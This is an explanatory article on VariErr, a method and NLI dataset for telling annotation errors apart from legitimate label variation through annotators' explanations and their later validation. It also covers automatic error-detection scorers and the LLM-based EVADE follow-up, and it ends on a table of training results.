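# VariErr: how Barbara Plank's group separates annotation errors from legitimate label variation

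## Annotation errors, legitimate disagreement and the task used to study them

Much language technology learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, and people who label the same text often choose different labels. VariErr is a method for telling which of those differences are mistakes and which are defensible readings, and also the name of an English dataset made with that method. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced both in *VariErr NLI* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Barbara Plank, the last author, works at LMU Munich and the Munich Center for Machine Learning. Leon Weber-Genzel and Siyao Peng, the joint first authors, worked in the same lab. Their co-author Marie-Catherine de Marneffe is a researcher at UCLouvain in Belgium.

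One item in the dataset shows the difficulty. It contains the words "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and four annotators had to decide whether it follows that "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down". Three answered that it does, because the picture hit Tommy's head. One of those three also answered that the sentence leaves the matter open, since Tommy may have hit another man. The grammar allows this reading because the sentence begins "As he stepped across the threshold", and "he" could be someone Tommy was waiting for.

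The fourth annotator answered that Tommy did not hurt his head, and explained that Tommy "is not hurt but rather bad strong emotion". Nothing in the sentence supports that. The annotator rejected this explanation on a later reading, as did two of the other three. The item therefore has three different labels, two based on fair readings of an ambiguous pronoun and one on a mistake.

### The task and the terms

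The annotators were doing natural language inference (NLI). In this task a person reads a premise, takes it to be true, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The best-known English collections are SNLI and MNLI. Items in their development sets have labels from five people, and researchers have usually treated the majority label as correct.

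NLI's designers meant it for ordinary readers, and the wording of the instructions leaves room for judgment. Some projects ask whether the hypothesis is "definitely correct", and others ask whether it is "most likely" true. Someone who thinks that Tommy probably hit his own head could reasonably answer neutral to the first question and entailment to the second. The task suits a study of labelling mistakes partly because it is not an obvious matter of taste or politics. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that demographic attributes often explain how people differ on toxic language but do not consistently explain how they differ on NLI.

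Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named plausible variation in annotation "human label variation". It can arise because a text is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, opinions really differ, or more than one answer is right. Researchers already had names for parts of this, including "human uncertainty" in computer vision, "contested labels" in human-computer interaction and "hard cases" in linguistics. Plank wanted one term for all of it, and she avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. The Tommy item supports this choice, since the annotator who gave two labels was not disagreeing with anybody. Plank accepts that a single correct answer makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird, but she objects to assuming one for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

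An annotation error, by contrast, is a label given for an invalid reason. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, name sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical trouble with the interface as typical causes. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce such errors, while in their view human label variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". So that researchers can identify errors item by item, VariErr counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it upholds none of the explanations given for it. Both definitions depend on the reason for a label, which the label alone does not show.

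### Two research traditions

Annotation error detection looks for wrong labels in finished datasets so that someone can correct or remove them. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, surveyed the research, reimplemented 18 methods and ran them on nine English datasets. Studies they cite found that around 2% of labels were wrong in several widely used datasets, and sometimes more than 5%. In one well-known collection of names, for example, the city of Durban is labelled "person".

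Klie and colleagues call a label incorrect if it differs from the "unique, true label" that the item should have. They acknowledge that some items have no such label. In "They were visiting relatives", for example, "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective, and neither choice is wrong. But their task begins with a dataset that has one label per item, so somebody would have to pick one of the Tommy item's three labels before any of the methods they survey could be applied. They also count it as a kind of error when annotators resolve the same ambiguity inconsistently across similar items. They leave the question of how well the methods find ambiguous items to future work.

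The other tradition starts from evidence that much of the variation is systematic. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 crowdworkers judge each of nearly 500 NLI items, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite the result as proof that disagreement in NLI can't be dismissed as noise. Plank divides responses to variation into two kinds. One resolves it, by taking a majority vote or discarding items on which people disagree. The other embraces it, for example by training a model on soft labels, which replace the single correct answer with a distribution over the possible labels.

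Perspectivism, the most developed form of the second response, means keeping and modelling individual annotators' judgments instead of merging them into one label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Weak perspectivists gather many judgments per item but may still reduce them to one label at the end. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgments through training or evaluation. Basile and colleagues extend the approach beyond matters of opinion. They point out that specialists who grade slides of ovarian cancer reach a kappa of only 0.25, on an agreement scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

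Researchers in this second tradition seldom ask which of the labels they preserve are mistakes. A soft label that puts 5% on contradiction trains a model to do the same, whether the annotators who chose contradiction had a valid reason or misread the text. Unreliable answers may not be rare. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which concerns the unstated links between sentences, also attributes part of the variation in its field to misinterpretation.

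Ten years before VariErr, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) examined both questions in a single set of data. *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* studied part-of-speech tagging, in which annotators mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Linguists disagree on whether "social" in "social media" is an adjective or part of a noun. The researchers collected 440 pairs of conflicting tags from newspaper text and asked three annotators with doctorates in linguistics whether each tag was plausible in its context. Only about 20% of the conflicting tags were errors, or less than 2% of all tags. The researchers also showed ten of the hard cases to nine members of a linguistics faculty, who disagreed among themselves on eight.

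They also trained a simple classifier to tell errors from hard cases. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 70% for errors on balanced data, and they concluded that with so few errors, learning to detect them "is often not worthwhile". That conclusion rested on one task and on features of the words' surface form. By 2022 Plank was calling the separation of errors from signal an important challenge that the field had largely overlooked. The three judges in the 2014 study saw a tag and its context but could not know why anyone had chosen it, a limit that matters for later work.

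### Why counting votes does not settle it

An obvious shortcut is to treat rare labels as errors. Two invented items, each with ten votes, show what goes wrong.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Votes | Reason for the one neutral vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria put her bicycle up for sale, and Tom took it. | Tom bought Maria's bicycle. | 9 entailment, 1 neutral | "Took" could mean that he stole it. |
| Maria sold her bicycle to Tom in May. | Tom bought a bicycle from Maria. | 9 entailment, 1 neutral | We do not know who bought it. |

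The one annotator who voted neutral on the bicycle that Tom "took" noticed a reading that the others missed, while the one who voted neutral on the sale in May overlooked the words "to Tom". The counts are identical, so any rule based only on counts must treat the two neutral votes alike. A majority vote discards both, and a soft label keeps both at 10%. If one reader in ten notices the second meaning of "took" and one in ten skips over "to Tom", the two items will look the same even with a thousand annotators.

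Real data at a larger scale behave in much the same way. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI, which has 100 crowd labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 3,113 come from SNLI and MNLI and were chosen because only three of the original five annotators had agreed on the label. The rest belong to a related task about which of two events better explains a story. With 100 votes, the majority label changed for about 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates apply only to the low-agreement items, and the changes amount to roughly 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

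Nie and colleagues could not clean such data by voting or use agreement between annotators to measure quality, because low agreement was what they wanted to record. Instead, they tested the workers on easy items, for which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had chosen the same label. Workers had to get five of these right to qualify, and about 40% of candidates for the NLI items failed. Those who passed went through a training phase, and their later work included hidden test items. Anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75% lost access.

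Even so, individual workers' accuracy on the easy items levelled off at around 92%. Some of the remaining 8% may be legitimate minority readings, but mistakes probably account for a good part of it. A label with five or eight votes out of 100 was therefore chosen about as often as careful workers depart from a near-unanimous answer.

One ChaosNLI item falls in this range. The premise describes a woman sitting on a bench and wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Ninety-three people chose neutral and seven chose entailment. Judging by the counts alone, those seven could all be slips, but entailment had been the majority label among the original five annotators, presumably because people who wear headphones are usually listening to something. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank quote another item, on whether a remark about technological advances also holds for electronics,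 which drew 82 votes for entailment, 17 for neutral and one for contradiction. Different ideas of how electronics relates to technology in general explain the entailment and neutral votes well enough, but the count doesn't show whether the contradiction vote was an error.

### Reasons given while labelling

A follow-up project collected the missing information about why each person chose a label. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had 48 native speakers of English relabel 122 MNLI items and explain every label they chose. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations, at least ten per item. The authors call an explanation ecologically valid if it comes from the same person who chose the label. Many earlier datasets don't meet this condition. In e-SNLI, the best-known collection of NLI explanations, annotators explained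 why a given "ground truth" label was right, even if they would have chosen a different one.

Explanations by outsiders are weaker evidence. An outsider can find a plausible argument for a label that began as a misclick, and can also miss the reading that a real annotator had in mind. If the outsider sees only the official label, the minority labels go unexplained. Outsiders' own opinions can also interfere. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an earlier version of the LiveNLI paper, cites research in which people were biased against explanations for labels they disagreed with.

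LiveNLI also allowed a comparison between linguists' analysis of why labels vary and annotators' own explanations. Nan-Jiang Jiang and de Marneffe, working as linguists, had earlier categorized most of the same items by the likely cause of variation. One of the LiveNLI authors then categorized the items again, using what the annotators had written. The two sets of categories agreed weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Part of the gap may exist because two people can apply the same scheme differently. But the explanations also revealed a cause missing from the linguists' scheme. On 28 of the 122 items, annotators had taken the hypothesis to be about different things. Given a claim that a commentator had a large following because of his views on air strikes, some judged whether the following was large and others whether those views were the reason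 for it.

Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons. In one example, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because they inferred that someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found 16 such cases. A label alone is therefore a poor basis for judging validity, so annotators for VariErr write a separate explanation for each label they choose.

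These explanations are still self-reports. Annotators picked a label first and then wrote their reason, so they could immediately rationalise a hasty choice. The advantage is that the person giving the reason at least knows what they chose.

The explanations in LiveNLI made it possible to distinguish legitimate rare labels from errors. The dataset included 12 items on which all five original MNLI annotators had agreed, yet some LiveNLI annotators chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons for them. Six responses, on three items, also differed from the rest, but their explanations showed that the annotators had misread the sentences. Jiang and colleagues identified these misreadings themselves while reading the responses. In VariErr, the annotators make this judgment, including the one who wrote the explanation.

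## How annotators explain labels and then judge them

Three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author each worked through the same 500 VariErr items twice. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew these items at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. ChaosNLI's creators had picked items with low agreement, so MNLI as a whole probably has lower error rates than those reported below.

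### Round 1: a reason for every label

In Round 1 each annotator read an item, chose one or more of the three labels, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. An annotator who found none of the labels suitable could answer "I don't know". The researchers discarded the 331 answers of this kind, which left 1,933 label-explanation pairs, nearly four per item. The explanations average about 14 words, according to *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), a later project in which language models do the annotators' work.

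Pairs and labels need separate counts because annotators judge pairs in Round 2, while the researchers decide whether each label is an error. If three annotators choose entailment for the same item, they produce three pairs but only one distinct label. The 1,933 pairs contain 878 distinct labels, an average of 1.76 per item.

### Round 2: judging the reasons

The same four annotators returned at least a month later. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of the dataset, puts the gap at two months. For each item, they saw every label-explanation pair from Round 1, including their own, in random order and without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". All four judged all 1,933 pairs, which gave 7,732 judgments, of which 158 were "I don't know".

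This is a narrower question than whether the label is the best one. Someone who would choose neutral can still accept a sensible argument for contradiction, and some annotators did. Round 2 collected only these judgments, so any reading that nobody wrote down in Round 1 is missing from the dataset. An annotator could even end up with no label. The one who thought Tommy was unhurt later rejected all five explanations for that item, including their own.

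Weber-Genzel and colleagues compare Round 2 to adjudication, the usual last step of an annotation project, in which annotators look at each other's labels and settle on one. In Round 2, annotators still see each other's work but don't have to agree. The researchers withheld names to reduce group dynamics. After a month or more, annotators might not recognise their own explanations either, which would give them less reason to defend a bad one. Even without names, though, a judge who sees one explanation for entailment and three for neutral can tell which label the group favoured.

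### What counts as an error

The researchers apply two tests to each pair. A pair is self-validated if the annotator who wrote it answers in Round 2 that the explanation makes sense. It is peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators answer that it does. "I don't know" does not count as approval in either test.

A label on an item is an error if none of the explanations given for it is self-validated. If even one is, the label is not an error, even if every other annotator who gave that label has changed their mind and peers reject the explanation.

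An item about Jesuits in Asia illustrates the rule. The premise is that some unnamed people made little effort to convert the local inhabitants, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. On rereading, one of them answered "I don't know" to their own explanation, which mentioned only territory, not conversion. The other three upheld theirs, so contradiction remains a valid label. One annotator had also chosen entailment, explaining that "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, and the explanation may have belonged to another item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected it, so entailment counts as an error.

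The annotator who wrote an explanation has the last word, rather than the peers, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues wanted a strict definition of error, under which all annotators reconsider their own earlier work in light of what the others wrote. Peng (2025), in *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference*, again compares this with adjudication. If two labels differ and an annotator changes one to match the other, projects conventionally treat the abandoned label as a corrected error. VariErr also relies on the annotator's change of mind, but the annotator doesn't have to adopt anyone else's label.

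Another argument for this choice is that when peers reject an explanation its author still defends, the two sides disagree, and human label variation consists of such disagreement. If peers could turn a label into an error by outvoting its author, the method would bring back the majority vote it was meant to replace. The drawback is that the result depends on how willing each annotator is to admit a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* finds that self-rejection varies strongly by annotator and hardly at all by item.

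### Two items on which the tests disagree

The annotators used all three labels on both item 72870c and item 116176c. In the first, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising supplements) "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they "can cost as much as $5". In the second, the premise is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that these students "will be delighted to see how sad it truly is".

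| Item | Label | Explanation | Does the author uphold it? | Peers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | No | 0 of 3 |
| Preprints | Neutral | The text mentions only how low the price may be. | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Preprints | Neutral | The text does not give the maximum cost. | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Preprints | Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | No | 2 of 3 |
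| Savor | Entailment | "Can savor" implies "will be delighted". | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Savor | Neutral | It is not clear whether the students will be delighted. | No | 2 of 3 |
| Savor | Neutral | They may be delighted or they may be tortured. | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Savor | Contradiction | "Savor means to understand. Not to enjoy." | No | 0 of 3 |

On the preprints item, entailment fails both tests and neutral passes both, but the tests give different results for contradiction. The annotator who chose contradiction later withdrew it, so it is an error, although two of the three peers thought the explanation made sense. One of those two had chosen neutral in Round 1 and upheld that label as well. The annotator who withdrew contradiction probably saw on rereading that a minimum of five cents doesn't limit the maximum, since the two neutral explanations make this point and the annotator accepted both.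 In this case, the annotator's revised judgment seems sounder than the peers' approval.

The "savor" item shows the opposite disagreement. The annotator who chose entailment upheld it, but only one of three peers agreed. The other two may have thought that being able to savor something is far from being delighted by it. But savoring something normally means enjoying it, so the text supports the reading, and VariErr keeps entailment as a valid label. A rule based on peer validation would have removed the label.

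The neutral label passes both tests on this item, but with a different explanation for each. Of the two annotators who chose it, one withdrew an explanation that two peers accepted, and the other upheld one that two peers rejected. The annotator who withdrew seems to have switched from neutral to entailment between the rounds, since in Round 2 this person rejected both neutral explanations and accepted the one for entailment.

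The two examples also show how much the judgments depend on wording. Annotators judge an explanation, and "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" does little more than repeat the hypothesis. If an annotator chose a defensible label, explained it badly and later rejected the explanation, the label would still count as an error unless another annotator had explained it better.

### What the validation removed

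| | Before validation | After self-validation | After peer validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-explanation pairs | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Distinct labels | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| of these, entailment | 263 | 210 | 177 |
| of these, neutral | 403 | 380 | 335 |
| of these, contradiction | 212 | 159 | 130 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

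Annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 label-explanation pairs, or 89%, and their peers validated 1,601, or 83%. The 221 pairs that their own writers did not uphold included every explanation for 129 labels. VariErr counts these labels as annotation errors, and they make up about 15% of all labels. A quarter of the contradiction labels and a fifth of the entailment labels are errors, compared with only 6% of the neutral ones. Removing the errors still leaves a good deal of variation, with an average of one and a half labels per item.

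For entailment and contradiction, peers also rejected most of the explanations that their authors rejected. For neutral, they rejected fewer than half. Of the 153 neutral pairs that failed at least one of the tests, 92 failed only because of the peers. The totals imply that another 26 failed both tests and that authors rejected the remaining 35 although peers had accepted them. The difference may arise because a neutral explanation usually claims that the text leaves something out, and whether that matters depends on how much a reader is willing to infer. People can disagree about that, or change their minds, without misreading anything.

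Weber-Genzel and colleagues write that 188 of the 500 items, or 37.6%, are "self-identified as errors". Plank (2024) repeats the figure as the share of items with self-identified errors in a workshop keynote, *From Human Label Variation and Model Uncertainty to Error Detection (and Back)?* It can't be the number of items with an erroneous label, because the dataset has only 129 such labels, two of them on the preprints item. Most likely it is the number of items on which at least one annotator did not uphold their own explanation. The 221 pairs that were not upheld could easily be spread over 188 items. Plank's slides also state the error rule for pairs instead of labels, which would make each of the 221 an error. The paper's figure for peer validation, 258 items, raises the same problem, since peer validation removed only 236 labels.

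### Two effects of the design

The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha, adapted for annotators who may choose several labels. Someone who chose entailment counts as partly agreeing with someone who chose both entailment and neutral. The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 and then to 0.69 is probably due partly to validation cleaning the data. Agreement also rose for each pair of annotators. Before validation, the six pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.42 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa. They scored between 0.44 and 0.61 after self-validation and between 0.64 and 0.72 after peer validation.

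But agreement rises partly because peer validation tends to remove minority labels and keep popular ones, since the people most likely to reject an explanation are those who chose a different label. Agreement would therefore rise even if every removed label were a legitimate reading. On the "savor" item, peer validation leaves only one explanation by one annotator, so no disagreement is possible. The 0.69 is therefore no evidence that peers are better at finding mistakes than the annotators who wrote the explanations.

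This objection applies less to the agreement of 0.50 after self-validation, because peers' verdicts cannot remove anything at that stage. But annotators who can see which label most of the explanations support may come to favour it, and withdrawing another label for that reason would raise agreement without correcting a mistake.

The error rule itself also makes labels chosen by fewer people more likely to become errors, because a label becomes an error only when everyone who chose it withdraws it. Annotators failed to uphold 11.4% of their own pairs. If each withdrew independently at that rate, a label chosen by one annotator would have an 11.4% chance of becoming an error, compared with 1.3% for two annotators and about 0.15% for three. Real withdrawals are not independent, since annotators who misread a sentence in the same way may all notice it later, but the chance still falls with each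 additional annotator.

The totals fit this pattern. By definition, a label is erroneous only if none of the annotators who explained it upheld their own explanation. The 129 errors therefore had at most 221 explanations in total, or an average of no more than 1.7 each, while the 749 surviving labels started with an average of at least 2.3. Zuo and colleagues noticed that the number of explanations per label rose slightly after validation. They suggest that many labels, especially erroneous ones, rest on a single explanation.

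Part of this pattern may reflect real differences in quality, because a label that several trained people choose independently is less likely to be a slip. But the rule would produce a similar pattern even without such differences, and the totals do not show how much of it comes from the rule. If three annotators misread a sentence and only two of them notice, the third keeps the label valid. Errors that several people share are therefore likely to be undercounted, while a lone annotator who gives up a defensible reading adds to the error count. VariErr was meant to judge labels by more than how many people chose them, but that number still affects which labels it marks as errors. Any method that predicts these errors by counting votes has an advantage for that reason alone.

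## Finding and removing errors with models

Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on Round 1 and 15 on Round 2. With four annotators and 500 items, that is nearly 20 minutes of work per item, and few projects could spend that long per item on a large dataset. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore also tested whether automatic methods could find the same errors.

The group had already worked on automatic error detection. In *ActiveAED*, Weber and Plank (2023) fed corrections back into the detector after every 50 checked examples and beat older methods on seven of eight datasets, but they simulated a single annotator who was always right. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) looked for errors in the data used to teach language models to follow instructions. Their best scorer beat a random ranking by 34 percentage points on errors the researchers had planted, but by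 only 13 and 10 points on two sets of natural errors. The errors in VariErr are also natural, and they occur among valid minority labels.

### The ranking task

A scorer receives the 500 items with their Round 1 labels, 878 item-label pairs in all, and ranks the pairs from most to least likely to be errors. The researchers compare this ranking with the 129 labels that VariErr counts as errors. Their main measure is average precision (AP). At each true error in the ranking, they calculate the share of labels up to and including that one that are errors, and AP is the average of these shares. If a list of ten labels has errors in first, third and sixth place, the shares are 100%, 67% and 50%, and the AP is 72%. A random ranking of the VariErr labels scores about 14.7%, the share of errors in the data.

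Datamaps, the first of the automatic scorers, relies on how easily a model learns each label. The researchers trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on all the Round 1 labels. After each pass through the data (an epoch), they recorded the probability that the model gave to each label. The error score is the average of these probabilities with a minus sign in front:

error score = −(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

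Here p₁ is the probability after the first epoch and E is the number of epochs. A label that fits the patterns in the rest of the data should soon get a high probability, while the probability of a wrong label should stay low. A label with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 scores −0.7. Another with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scores −0.3, so it ranks as more suspect.

Metadata Archaeology uses the same training record but also needs examples of known errors. For each label, it finds the 20 others whose probabilities changed most similarly during training and scores the label by the share of errors among them. The researchers supplied the correct answers for one half of the dataset to score the other half, then swapped the halves.

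Plank's group used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate Round 2. The prompt contained the premise, the hypothesis and all the label-explanation pairs for the item, and asked for the probability that each explanation made sense for its label. Labels whose explanations had the lowest average probability came first in the ranking. In the one example the paper prints, the item about newspaper preprints, the model gave 0.0 to the explanation for entailment, 0.9 and 0.8 to the two for neutral, and 0.9 to the one for contradiction, which its author had withdrawn. Two peers had made the same misjudgment when they accepted that explanation.

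The other scorers use only human answers. Two count how many people chose a label, either among the 100 crowdworkers of ChaosNLI or among VariErr's four annotators. Two more use the peers' approvals from Round 2, leaving out the verdict of the person who wrote the explanation. On the "savor" item, one explanation for neutral received two approvals and the other received one, so the label scores 3 if the approvals are summed and 1.5 if they are averaged. The sum partly reflects how many people chose the label, because each explanation they wrote for it can add approvals.

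### What the scorers found

| Scorer | Uses explanations or verdicts on them? | AP (%) | Errors among the top 100 | AP when used to break ties in VariErr counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | No | 14.7 | 14.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 17.6 | 21 | 37.6 |
| Metadata Archaeology | No | 17.7 | 18.3 | 44.2 |
| Datamaps | No | 22.8 | 23.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 31.3 | 46 | 47.4 |
| ChaosNLI label counts | No | 32.5 | 35 | 49.8 |
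| VariErr label counts | No | 40.8 | 42 | – |
| Averaged peer approvals | Yes | 42.2 | 46 | 47.8 |
| Summed peer approvals | Yes | 46.5 | 47 | 47.8 |

GPT-4 did best among the models. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect, 46 were errors, almost as many as in the top 100 ranked by summed peer approvals. But its AP was 15 points lower, because AP also depends on the order within the top 100 and on where the remaining errors rank.

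The comparison favored the two GPT models, because VariErr defines an error by what an annotator later thought of an explanation, and only those models were given the explanations. Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology had only the sentences and labels. Even with the explanations, though, GPT-3.5 barely beat a random ranking.

The sentences may contain little information about which labels people will withdraw. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found almost no connection between sentence length, shared words or negation and which explanations annotators reject on rereading. By contrast, a difference of one standard deviation between annotators about triples the odds of self-rejection. The list of 878 pairs doesn't include who chose each label. A scorer with that information might do considerably better, but partly by learning which annotators readily admit mistakes.

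Weber-Genzel and colleagues also examined which valid labels the methods mistook for errors. For the GPT models and the human-based scorers, at most 11 of the top 100 labels were the only valid label on their item. The rest were either errors or valid labels on items with legitimate variation. GPT-4, the best model, had 54 false alarms, so at least 43 of them were valid labels on items with legitimate variation. Most of its false alarms therefore came from confusing variation with error, the distinction VariErr was built to test. Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology also flagged many labels on items with only one valid answer, and between 18 and 30 of their top 100 were the only valid label on their item.

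Counting VariErr's own labels, without reading any text, gives an AP of 40.8. This beats the ChaosNLI counts, and the researchers conclude that a few trained annotators can be more useful for finding errors than a hundred crowdworkers. They may be right, but the comparison is not a fair test because the VariErr counts, unlike the crowdworkers' votes, come from the same four people whose withdrawals define the errors.

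The same objection applies to the highest score on the benchmark, 50.4. VariErr counts can take only four values, so many labels tie, and the researchers used the other scorers to order the tied labels. Datamaps worked best, while GPT-3.5 made the ranking worse. The Datamaps gain of nearly ten points over the counts is more impressive than the total, because the link between counts and errors can't help order labels with the same count. Datamaps scores also have little or no correlation with those from GPT-4 and the human-based scorers, which may be why they improve the ranking.

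These results are from early 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The most recent scores on this ranking appear to come from the EVADE project, whose language models also date from 2024. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) use VariErr for a different purpose, to model how individual annotators explain their labels. A current model would probably judge the explanations better than GPT-4 did. It is hard to guess how much that would raise the AP, because a sound judgment of an explanation does not always predict whether its author withdrew it.

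### Letting people make the final decision

Several projects in 2026 use models to decide which labels people should check. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models ranks 4,917 items by how strongly the models' answers conflict with the existing label, and experts then judge the suspicious cases. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) takes a similar approach to two collections of sentences paired with translations into formal logic, one of which also has NLI labels. About 42% of the examples examined in each collection contained errors. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

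Such projects need people who can tell a wrong label from an unpopular one, and a good detection rate does not always show that anyone has done so. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, report that 81% of the items their method flags are "mislabeled or subjective", compared with 3% of the rest. That result is useful for someone who wants to drop every doubtful item from a test, but someone who wants to preserve variation needs to know how many of the 81% are mislabelled and how many have more than one good answer.

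### EVADE: models write and judge the explanations

EVADE uses language models for both of VariErr's rounds. Zuo and colleagues released it in November 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. They used four open models: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion, and two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, so their count is a rough measure of a model's size.

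In the first step, the researchers gave a model a premise, a hypothesis and one of the three labels, and asked it to list every distinct reason why that label was right. The prompt allowed the model to give no reason if the label seemed false, but the models rarely did so. Three of them gave reasons for all three labels on nearly every item. The smaller Qwen model gave reasons for an average of 2.87 labels per item, whereas VariErr's annotators had chosen 1.76. The smaller Llama model alone wrote 8,845 explanations, over four times as many as the annotators. The researchers removed 60 faulty outputs by hand, including 17 in which Llama-70B had written a note instead of a reason, such as a statement that no explanation existed.

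Next, each model scores its own explanations from 0 to 1 for how well they support the label. Zuo and colleagues tried showing the model one explanation at a time, all of its own explanations for the item, and the explanations from all four models, about 42 per item. The models gave higher scores when shown only one. Llama-70B's scores averaged 0.85 in that setting, compared with 0.65 when it was shown all its own explanations and 0.64 when it was shown all four models'.

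In the last step, a label counts as an error and is dropped if every explanation for it scores below a threshold, by analogy with VariErr's rule. The thresholds range from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the model and setting. The researchers chose them by looking for a close match with ChaosNLI's crowd distributions and good agreement with the labels that people had validated in VariErr. EVADE therefore still depended on human judgments, at least for calibration. It also kept more labels than people did. With all explanations in view, Llama-70B kept 2.33 labels per item, compared with 1.50 in VariErr after self-validation.

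The researchers then used the average score of each label's explanations to rank the VariErr labels, with the same 129 errors as the target:

| Model | AP (%), one explanation in view | AP (%), the model's own in view | AP (%), all models' in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Llama-70B | 18.4 | 22.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 16.4 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 18.8 | 16.7 | 18.8 |

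Only Llama-70B, when given all the explanations, beat Datamaps, and several results were no better than chance. More context helped Llama-70B considerably but did not help the other three models. Even the best score was below the 31.3 that GPT-4 reached in 2024.

The low scores may partly reflect a mismatch between what EVADE measures and how VariErr defines an error. GPT-4 judged the explanations that annotators had written, whereas EVADE tests whether a model can write a convincing argument for the label. A capable model can often do so even for a label that a person chose by mistake. On the item about Jesuits in Asia, for example, a model arguing for entailment would at least write about Jesuits, not about a nonexistent speaker. Zuo and colleagues also note that this evaluation is difficult because the models explain nearly every label.

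Other evidence suggests caution about replacing human annotators with models. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), including VariErr co-author de Marneffe, gave language models the same NLI instructions as people. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but their individual judgments and patterns of disagreement were peculiar to them, and their explanations were longer and less varied in style. The researchers conclude that models are not "drop-in replacements" for human annotators.

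### Does removing the errors improve training?

Zuo and colleagues also tested the cleaned data by training two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, first on MNLI's 392,000 single-label examples and then on different versions of the VariErr labels. In the second stage, every label still present on an item received equal weight. They then measured how well the models predicted the votes of the 100 crowdworkers on 550 other ChaosNLI items.

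Two measures compared the model's predictions with the crowd's labels. The F1 score compares the predicted labels with the crowd's, and higher is better. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. Lower is better, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. In its usual form, KL divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the three labels, where p is the crowd's share for a label and q is the model's.

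| Labels used in the second stage | BERT F1 | BERT KL | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr Round 1, unchanged | 0.584 | 0.170 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Round 1 without human-identified errors | 0.550 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Round 1 without errors identified by Llama-70B (all explanations in view) | 0.610 | 0.192 | 0.676 | 0.181 |
| Round 1 without errors identified by Qwen-7B (its own explanations in view) | 0.623 | 0.170 | 0.665 | 0.159 |
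| Llama-70B's labels before validation | 0.450 | 0.118 | 0.331 | 0.119 |
| Llama-70B's labels after validation (all explanations in view) | 0.621 | 0.072 | 0.635 | 0.082 |
| ChaosNLI crowd distributions | 0.653 | 0.071 | 0.699 | 0.055 |

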